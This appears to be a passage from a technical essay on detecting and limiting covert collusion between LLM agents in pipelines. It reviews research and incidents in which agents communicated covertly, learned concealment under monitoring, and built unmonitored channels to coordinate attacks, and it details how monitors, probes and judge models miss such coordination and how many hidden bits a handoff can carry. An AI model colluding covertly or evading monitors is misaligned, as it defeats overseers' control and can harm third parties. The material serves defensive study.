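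*ADOPT* (2025) selects prompts for all steps together because the effect of one prompt may depend on the others. None of these three papers measures whether steps rely on unstated features, so this reliance remains a conjecture for tuned pipelines. It is plausible because Sculley and colleagues described trained models at Google that had adapted to each other's errors.

A metamorphic test rewrites a stored extraction record in an equivalent form, for instance by reversing the order of the years, and reruns the later steps. If the report changes more often than it does when those steps are rerun on the original record, a later step is using something that the contract doesn't mention. To find a convention that steps share, the developer can switch one step to a model from another family and look for new disagreements.

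### Deliberately hidden messages

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that some recent frontier agents communicated covertly in tests. Training agents against a monitor can also teach them concealment, according to earlier research cited by Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*

Unauthorised coordination has also occurred outside such experiments. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, mention a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents in isolated environments created unmonitored communication channels and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. These agents had considerable freedom, unlike steps in a fixed pipeline.

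A check on one message can miss all three kinds of coordination because the message may be acceptable, with a correct figure and a valid form. The problem lies in why the step produced this message rather than another acceptable one, or in what the next step infers from it beyond its stated content. Detecting this usually requires comparing runs, for the reason given in the theorem about single-run monitors.

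### How much can a handoff carry?

A developer who can't detect hidden information can still limit how much of it fits into a handoff. The idea goes back to Butler Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, which *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies to AI agents. In this problem, a customer gives confidential data to a service program, and the program's owner receives a copy of the bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount billed. One solution is for the customer to write the bill and the owner to accept or reject it. Where a channel like this can't be removed, Lampson suggested reducing its capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows.

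A message that can take *m* acceptable forms carries at most log₂ *m* bits. Here *m* includes only the forms that pass the gate, so an accurate gate also limits hidden communication. The table gives estimates for the filing pipeline.

| What a step passes on | Acceptable forms | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A growth rate that code recomputes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two correct records in either order | 2 | 1 bit |
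| A field with eight allowed values | 8 | 3 bits |
| The number of one of 4,000 paragraphs in the filing | 4,000 | About 12 bits |
| A 200-word note with one bit of free choice per word | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

The last row is based on a rough guess that a writer can choose freely between two options at each word. The table also leaves out other signals, such as how long a call takes or how many retries it needs. Capacity adds up across calls, so a field that carries 3 bits per call could carry 3,000 bits in 1,000 calls.

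Narrowing a handoff can make the report worse. Suppose the 200-word note includes the fact that half the company's growth came from buying a competitor. If the developer replaces the note with a field whose eight values include "acquisition" and "restatement", the writing step will have a record of the acquisition but not of how much it mattered. Bu and colleagues showed experimentally how much such losses can reduce accuracy.

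It is better if the extraction step returns a paragraph number and the program copies that paragraph from the filing. The writing step then gets the full explanation, while the extraction step controls about 12 bits instead of 200. If the program always passes on the revenue table and its notes, the extraction step controls none of that text.

Schroeder de Witt mainly argues that a channel with little capacity can still cause great harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis or, in the earlier investment example, whether a client owns shares in the company. Agents that can work out which fact matters most could use the whole channel to send it. Narrowing a field from 200 bits to 3 may therefore do nothing to protect a yes-or-no secret, and the developer should keep such a secret from the step altogether.

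### Auditing who benefits

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look for collusion in agents' actions as well as their messages. Their agents share a task with a known scoring rule, such as dividing software jobs among engineers. They calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. A suspected coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. A judge model also reads the conversations and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

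In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but did not suggest that they collude. The experiment compared 19 models with and without this channel.

| Effect of the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's collusion rating | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition's advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The judge rated the agents' conversations as more collusive, but the agents did not reliably gain from talking this way. GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage in a larger test, but the researchers had picked it because its earlier result was high. Some of the change in conversation may also be innocent. A rating of 2 on one of the judge's three scales means coordination that could be normal cooperation, and in one of the paper's examples an agent only suggests avoiding duplicate work.

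When agents had instructions to favour their coalition, auditing their private channel reduced the coalition's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. A monitor read the messages and reported any coalition planning to the whole group.

Colosseum has no detection or false-alarm rate, because it measures average effects and does not classify individual runs. It also assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to the suspected group and can score every possible choice. Such scoring can be possible for a job allocation, but a written report has no comparable scoring rule.

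### Looking for dependence between agents

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for collusion between agents from different organisations, where the auditor sees only messages, tool calls and timing. Its main signal is mutual information, which measures how much an agent's output reveals about an outcome, such as who wins an auction. The detector also shuffles the agents' identities to test whether a pattern depends on which agent did what, and checks for unusual wording, timing and tool use. It combines these signals and sets its alarm threshold using honest runs, so that at most 1% or 0.1% of them should trigger it.

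The paper has no measured detection or false-alarm rates. Ghanem labels all the figures in its results tables, such as 98% detection, as placeholders for future experiments.

Its theoretical limit does not depend on those experiments. Let *α* be the false-alarm rate and *d* the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, a measure of how much the two differ in what the auditor can see. No detector can then catch more than

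*α* + √(*d*/2)

of the cases. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and *d* = 0.005, the limit is 6%. Combining observations raises it. For 100 independent observations, *d* adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%, although a real detector may do much worse. An auditor looking for weak signals therefore has to keep traces and analyse many runs together.

A pipeline needs a different version of this test, because a writing step is supposed to depend on the extraction step, whereas dependence between rival bidders is suspicious. The auditor has to hold fixed the content the writing step is supposed to use and check whether its output depends on anything else, as in the earlier test that changes only whether the client owns shares.

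### Detection rates that researchers have measured

Mohsin and Rahman measured how often detectors caught a related problem. In their simulations, three to eight agents discussed a case and then voted. In 1,000 discussions, some agents had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence did not support. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms in 1% of 1,900 other discussions and tested it before the vote.

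| Detector | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word counts | Messages | 20% |
| Best judge model | Public conversation | 25% |
| Probe trained on the agents' decisions | The model's internal state | 45% |
| Probe trained on instructed colluders | The model's internal state | 86% |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The 86% overstates how well the probe detects collusion, because the probe mostly detected the secret instruction. The researchers included agents that had received the same instruction and refused it. With the instruction visible, the probe almost always ranked a colluder above a refuser. When the researchers removed the instruction from the text that the model processed, the probe did so only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rose and colleagues earlier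 reported almost perfect detection with probes, but their main results have the same weakness because their colluders had instructions and their honest agents did not.

Reading the messages more carefully would not close the gap. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Rose and colleagues also examined collusion that nobody had instructed, and in one setting the transcript mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 cases. But agents sometimes collude openly. In another set of conversations, the agents stated their agreement, so a simple word-based classifier did well, while Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a judge model to find explicit agreements between agents to accept each other's work.

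Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if collusion is rare. If collusion occurred in one run in 1,000, the best judge model would raise about 40 false alarms for every real case it caught, and the best probe about 12. The probes also need access to the model's internal state, which developers don't have when they use a closed model through its provider.

### Is honest error the more pressing problem?

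In a pipeline like the filing example, ordinary errors are almost certainly a bigger concern than collusion between steps. Shapiro and colleagues found that outputs with a valid form often had faulty content, and Weng and colleagues found that widely used systems lack many basic checks. By contrast, Colosseum found no reliable gain from a private channel, and most of the detection experiments used agents instructed to collude. Steps in a fixed pipeline also have little opportunity to collude. Each call usually starts without memory of earlier runs, and the extraction step gets no reward for misleading the analyst.

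The main argument against this view is that researchers have looked much harder for honest errors than for collusion. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and calls collusion between agents severely under-studied. When most attempts leave no visible sign, a low number of known cases is also weak evidence that collusion is rare. Collusion could also do more damage per case, because it can favour the same party every time, while random errors partly cancel out.

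Developers rarely have to choose between addressing honest errors and addressing hidden messages, though. Shared conventions and unstated reliance are themselves honest errors, and fixed fields, checks against the filing and source text copied by the program help with both problems. These measures are worth adding for accuracy alone. A separate collusion audit makes sense when agents remember earlier runs, share a reward, hold information that they must not pass on, or approve each other's work.
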